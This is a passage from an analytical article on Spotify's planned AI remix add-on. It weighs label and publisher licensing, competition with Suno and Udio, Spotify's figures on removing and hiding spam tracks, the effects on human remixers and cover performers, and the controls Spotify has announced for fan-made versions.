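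Offering a fuller catalogue requires more licences from publishers. In 2024, the National Music Publishers' Association, which represents most American publishers, warned Spotify that launching remix tools without its members' permission could infringe their rights. Billboard later predicted that Spotify would have a piecemeal catalogue, like MashApp and Hook, unless it won those publishers over. Sony's and Warner's publishing arms have still not announced licences for the add-on.

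### Could it happen without Spotify?

Söderström told analysts on the same call that ordinary generative music would happen with or without Spotify, but "this product will not happen without us". The licensing record does not support the second claim. All four of Spotify's partners for the add-on have also licensed Udio, and so has Warner. Universal announced its ElevenLabs platform five weeks after the call.

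In Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, also predicted that Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability would all launch ways for fans to remix music they love. He called Spotify a partner, which suggests that Warner may eventually join the add-on, but he did not announce a licence for it.

Spotify also plans to learn from listeners' choices, as Suno already does. Suno generates two versions of each song and improves its models using signals about which one the user prefers. More than 100 million people have used Suno, so it can collect large amounts of preference data. Spotify's data would be more useful for remixes, because its listeners would be comparing versions of songs they know.

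Spotify's strongest advantage is that it already has both the customers and the original songs. Among people who use AI music generators every month in the US, UK, Canada and Australia, 68% pay for a music subscription, compared with 36% of all consumers, according to MIDiA figures that Hu cites. Spotify could sell many of them an add-on without asking them to install another app. At $4 to $5, the add-on would cost existing Premium subscribers less than Suno's cheapest paid plan, but anyone who also had to buy Premium would pay more.

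With those advantages, Spotify is better placed than its rivals to reach a large audience, but it is not indispensable. Its rivals still have to turn their licences into products that people will use. Klay has had agreements with all three major labels for a year, but there is no report that fans can use its service yet.

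## Would licensed remixes displace unwanted AI music or add to it?

The add-on could do both. Some fans who now make unauthorised AI covers might switch to a licensed tool, but many subscribers would make versions that would not otherwise exist. Neither change would reduce spam much, because people upload it to collect royalties.

### Spotify's case for a licensed tool

In the Investor Day speech that On Point later broadcast, Charlie Hellman compared AI music to the "Wild West". He argued that people are already using AI to rework songs, and that artists neither control the results nor earn from them. According to Spotify, he told investors that this was "exactly the kind of problem Spotify was built to solve". When the company launched in 2008, many listeners were downloading music illegally. Spotify now wants to let people rework songs with AI on terms that give artists control and income.

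Alex Norström made a similar case a few days later in a *Financial Times* interview that The Irish Times republished. He said there were "a lot of rogue attempts" at AI music and that he wanted Spotify to be "the one that's legal". He accepted that some hostility to AI was reasonable and blamed it on "misaligned AI". Irish Examiner's *Spotify boss defends move to AI-generated music* summarises his position as offering a better alternative to piracy and slop (low-quality AI material).

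Tatiana Cirisano of MIDiA told On Point that it was better to give fans a way to do what they already wanted than to try to stop them. She thinks the industry learned this from Napster, the file-sharing service that record companies sued in 1999. She also thinks Spotify wants to compete for the time its users spend on services like Suno. Spotify could win some of that time even if no unauthorised covers disappeared.

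On Point played an example of the AI music Spotify's service would compete with. Someone had made the song with Suno by asking for Motown, disco and a "King of Pop falsetto", which describes Michael Jackson without naming him. A licensed tool could let the same person rework a real Jackson recording and pay his estate. But Jackson made his best-known albums for a Sony label, and Sony has not licensed Spotify's add-on.

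A fan will switch to Spotify's service only if it offers the song and the change she wants, and she can use the result as she would have used the unauthorised one. If she makes AI covers for TikTok videos, a version that plays only on Spotify is a poor replacement.

Licensed remixes could replace some unauthorised AI covers and still increase the total amount of AI music. Suppose subscribers make 100 versions, and 20 of them each replace an unauthorised AI cover. There would be 20 fewer unauthorised covers but 80 more AI tracks overall. The original artists might be better off, but a listener who dislikes AI music would have more of it to avoid.

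### What Spotify deleted and what it only hid

Spotify published new figures on unwanted music on 20 October 2026, and news outlets interpreted them differently. The table shows them alongside the figure Spotify gave in September 2025.

| Date of statement | Number of tracks | What Spotify did | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 75 million | Deleted them as spam | Previous 12 months |
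| October 2026 | More than 75 million | Deleted them for serious or repeated rule violations | Not stated |
| October 2026 | More than 50 million | Stopped recommending them, without necessarily deleting them | 2026 to date |

EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) makes these distinctions most clearly. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, says the 75 million deletions happened in the last year, but Spotify did not give that period. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, correctly separates deleted tracks from hidden ones but says the 50 million were hidden in the last year rather than in 2026.

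Spotify's Sam Duboff also gave the 75 million figure in July, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026). Spotify has now used the same number three times in 13 months. It may be repeating the 2025 figure or may have deleted a similar number again, so the figures don't show whether deletions are rising. Adding the two October figures together could count some tracks twice, because Spotify may have hidden them before deleting them.

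Some of the 75 million tracks Spotify removed were made without AI, although the headline of Paul (2026), *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, suggests they were all AI-generated. Spotify also counts duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks as spam, none of which requires AI. To find such tracks, the company combines listeners' behaviour, upload patterns and track information with detection software from several other companies. It admits that AI detection "has limitations" and will get harder, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

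#### How many people listen to it?

Deezer, which runs its own detection software, now receives about 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, according to Whittaker's *Do you really want a stranger remixing your record?* (2026). Deezer reported about 20,000 a day in April 2025.

Fully AI-made music accounts for a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Deezer said in June 2025 that such tracks made up about 18% of uploads but only 0.5% of plays. In January 2026 it said that up to 85% of the plays they received in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone had used bots to play them and collect royalties. On these figures, about 500 of every 100,000 plays would be of AI-made tracks, and as few as 75 of those might come from real listeners. The shares may have changed since, as the number of uploads has grown.

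A remix tool could compete for those 75 plays but would not affect the other 425, because the people running the bots do not care what the music sounds like. Spotify has to fight bot plays with fraud detection whether or not it launches the add-on.

Deezer's figures also miss much of what Spotify hopes to replace, because fans post many altered songs on TikTok and YouTube. Hellman spoke of a "surge" of covers and remixes, but Spotify's account of his speech contains no estimate of how many there are or how many people hear them.

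### Did legal services replace piracy?

Research on piracy gives Spotify's argument some support. Brett Danaher and colleagues found in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010) that piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% after the American broadcaster withdrew them from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. When NBC returned to iTunes the following year, piracy fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant. Removing a legal option evidently sent people to piracy, but restoring it did not clearly bring them back, so fans who already use unauthorised AI tools may be similarly slow to switch.

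Spotify itself is a more encouraging example. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (2015), Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that between 2013 and 2015 it reduced music piracy, but also reduced legal sales by about one track for every 137 streams. At their figure of $0.007 a stream, 137 streams earned 96 cents, compared with 82 cents for the lost sale, so record companies roughly broke even.

Fan-made versions from the add-on could likewise replace some unauthorised covers while also taking plays from original recordings and human performers' covers.

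Spotify's success against piracy may be hard to repeat, however. People who pirated a song wanted the same recording as people who streamed it, and Spotify offered nearly all popular music, including in a free version with advertisements. The add-on would cost extra, start with an incomplete catalogue, and compete with free tools that let people keep what they make.

YouTube is a closer comparison because it handles material that fans make themselves. Its Content ID system, introduced in 2007, compares uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted material. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take a share of the advertising money. Rights holders choose to take the money in more than 90% of cases.

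Content ID shows that rights holders will often accept fans' unauthorised work if they are paid for it. But YouTube made money from the videos where fans had already posted them, without asking fans to switch services or pay a fee. Spotify is asking fans to change what they do, so Content ID is better evidence that licensing can work than that fans will abandon unlicensed tools.

### Could fan-made versions crowd out human musicians?

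The composer Ed Newton-Rex fears that shared remixes would drown out other songs. If 1% of Spotify's Premium subscribers bought the add-on and each made ten versions a month, together they would make about a million a day, 11 times the number of AI tracks Deezer receives a day. Within about three and a half months, fan-made versions would outnumber the roughly 100 million tracks in Spotify's catalogue.

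The best reply is that most of these versions need never reach anyone else, if Cirisano is right that making them will be the main attraction. A version that stays in its maker's library competes only with the other music that person plays. Deezer's figures also show that a very large number of uploads can attract very few plays.

But unlike anonymous AI tracks, fan-made versions would carry the titles of famous songs, and remixes could include the original singer's real voice. Someone searching for an old ballad might find 50 fan-made versions above a new recording by a little-known singer. So Newton-Rex's fear is reasonable if Spotify mixes fan-made versions into ordinary search results and recommendations, but much less so if it keeps them separate.

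Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* raises the related worry that songs by artists who decline to take part could become harder to discover if songs that fans can remix attract more activity and appear in more playlists. This would happen only if Spotify's recommendation software counted activity around fan-made versions in the original's favour, and Spotify has not said whether it will.

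Famous songs would probably benefit most. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, expects the tool to favour older songs "that were already winning". Söderström has argued that it would help older artists whose songs need new attention. Both could be right about different musicians, but fans can only choose to remix songs they know, so a well-known band from the 1980s has a much better chance of being remixed than an obscure one.

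#### Human remixers and cover performers

Musicians who make remixes and covers for a living have more direct reasons to worry. Imanbek Zeikenov, a teenager working for a railway in Kazakhstan, made the remix that turned Saint Jhn's "Roses" into a hit. He made it without permission, but a label later released it officially, and it won him a Grammy in 2021. A subscriber who made an equally good version with Spotify's tool might receive no money and have no rights to sell to a label.

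Cover performers could lose plays to fan-made versions. Suppose a pianist's version of a hit gets 1,000 plays a month, which earn $5.60 for her recording at the rates in the earlier royalty example. If 200 of those plays move to fan-made versions, she loses $1.12. Under the reported plan, the royalties from those 200 plays would go to the original artist, who may have had no share of her recording royalties.

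In Spotify's defence, few people who pay $4.50 to play with a song would otherwise have hired a remixer. Labels can also make cheap remixes with other AI software, whether or not Spotify sells this tool. The risk is greatest for people who make routine versions, such as slowed-down tracks and simple dance mixes. Subscribers may not be able to reproduce the work of a remixer with a recognisable style, and cover performers can still play concerts.

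### The version the artist chose

Kołodziej's main objection is artistic. He describes a song as "a pile of decisions", such as keeping a vocal take in which the singer's voice cracks because the perfect take meant nothing. He thinks a devoted fan wants to know those decisions better, and that Spotify would be charging fans to undo them.

Kołodziej does not object to covers by people. Johnny Cash's version of "Hurt" and Jimi Hendrix's version of Bob Dylan's "All Along the Watchtower" changed the songs greatly, but he argues that both men brought something of themselves to the music and risked embarrassment. He writes that AI can make a variation but cannot supply a person's reason for needing to make it.

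The original recording would still be available, and artists who feel as Kołodziej does can refuse to take part. Musicians have never had complete control over which version of a song people remember. Trent Reznor, who wrote "Hurt", said after hearing Cash's recording that the song no longer felt like his, and he came to admire Cash's version. Some fans will also have personal reasons for wanting their own version. A father might want a gentle arrangement of a loud song for his daughter's wedding.

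This reply works less well for listeners who first hear a song through a fan-made version. They may not know that the singer never chose the cheerful beat behind her voice. A link to the original would help only if they noticed it. Kołodziej's objection is strongest when Spotify plays fan-made versions to people who did not ask for them.

### Is Spotify selling what it tries to suppress?

Spotify's critics see a contradiction between deleting AI music and selling a tool to make it. Kołodziej compares fan-made versions with artificial streaming, in which bots play tracks to make them seem popular. He accepts that real people would play the fan-made versions, but says the music itself would be artificial and still distort the market.

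In 2025, Spotify said one reason it fights spam is that spam can dilute the royalty pool and take attention from artists who follow the rules. Licensed remixes and covers could do both if enough people played them. They differ from bots, because a person playing a remix she likes is not deceiving anyone, and from unauthorised voice clones, because they are made with consent.

In the same 2025 statement, Spotify told musicians that it "does not create or own music". That claim will be harder to maintain once Spotify supplies software that generates new recordings, even if subscribers choose the songs and Spotify claims no copyright. The company will also have more reason to promote fan-made versions than music made with Suno, because the fan-made versions advertise a product it sells.

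Some listeners object that using the tool wouldn't be creative. Ross quotes a Reddit user who said that Spotify was "totally diminishing creators" by making music seem so easy to create. Matthew Smith, a musician from Minneapolis who contacted On Point, argued that creativity takes hours of writing, testing and mental effort, and that Spotify was disguising AI as part of that process. People who enjoy karaoke might reply that an activity can be worthwhile without being difficult. This is a better response to complaints about fans enjoying themselves than to complaints about Spotify presenting them as music makers.

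NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that SZA described feeling "at war" with AI in March. In July, Lorde criticised a Spotify feature that uses AI to summarise and describe songs, and asked for artists to be able to opt out. Neither remark was about the add-on, but Lorde's complaint shows that Spotify has not offered artists the same choice over all of its AI features.

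### Which controls would apply to fan-made versions?

Spotify wrote most of its AI music rules for tracks that people upload from outside the service. It has announced very little about how it will label, recommend or remove what subscribers make with its own tool.

| Control | Spotify's existing approach | Announced for the add-on by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Badges for AI-generated artist identities; voluntary credits for AI use | Links to the original track and artist, but no AI label |
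| Search | Shows the badges in results | No separate results |
| Recommendations | Excludes badged artists by default; tries to exclude spam | No rule |
| Limits on output | Looks for mass uploads and duplicates | No limit; Kobalt mentions unspecified "guardrails" |
| Removal by the artist | Lets some artists approve releases that name them | Opt-in, but no way to remove individual versions |
| Voice imitation | Requires permission from the artist imitated | Consent in general, but no separate rule for voices |

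Spotify's "AI Persona" badge would probably miss fan-made versions. Spotify introduced it in September for profiles that appear to represent a person who does not exist. Fortune (2026) gives the example of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that used AI-generated photographs of its members and attracted many plays in 2025. Spotify says the badge concerns an artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a remix of a real singer would not qualify, however much of it came from AI. The voluntary AI credits would fit better, and Spotify could add them automatically because it would know which tracks came from its tool.

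Recommendations matter more than labels for the crowding-out problem. By default, Spotify does not recommend music by AI Personas to people who do not follow them. It could treat fan-made versions similarly and play them only to people who had asked for them. Even without such a rule, its spam filter might hide many of them, since thousands of versions of one song could look like duplicates and listeners would skip the bad ones. Spotify would have to decide whether to exempt its own product from the filter.

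Spotify could also let listeners hide fan-made versions altogether. Houghton reports that Deezer already has a switch for hiding AI songs. A similar option on Spotify would address most complaints from people who do not want AI in their playlists, while others could still use the tool.

Spotify could also limit how many versions people publish without limiting how many they make. If each of the three million subscribers in the earlier example could publish only one of their ten monthly versions, the number available to other listeners would fall from 30 million a month to three million. Making versions private by default might reduce the number further.

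Artists would need help to use a right of removal. Norström told investors that one song could become 10,000. If each version lasted three and a half minutes, an artist would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to hear them all. She could realistically check only the most popular versions and those that listeners reported. Spotify is testing a tool called Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists review releases before they appear on their profiles. EconoTimes reports that Spotify plans to offer the tool to all artists by the end of 2026. Spotify designed it for music that distributors deliver and has not said whether it will work for fan-made versions.
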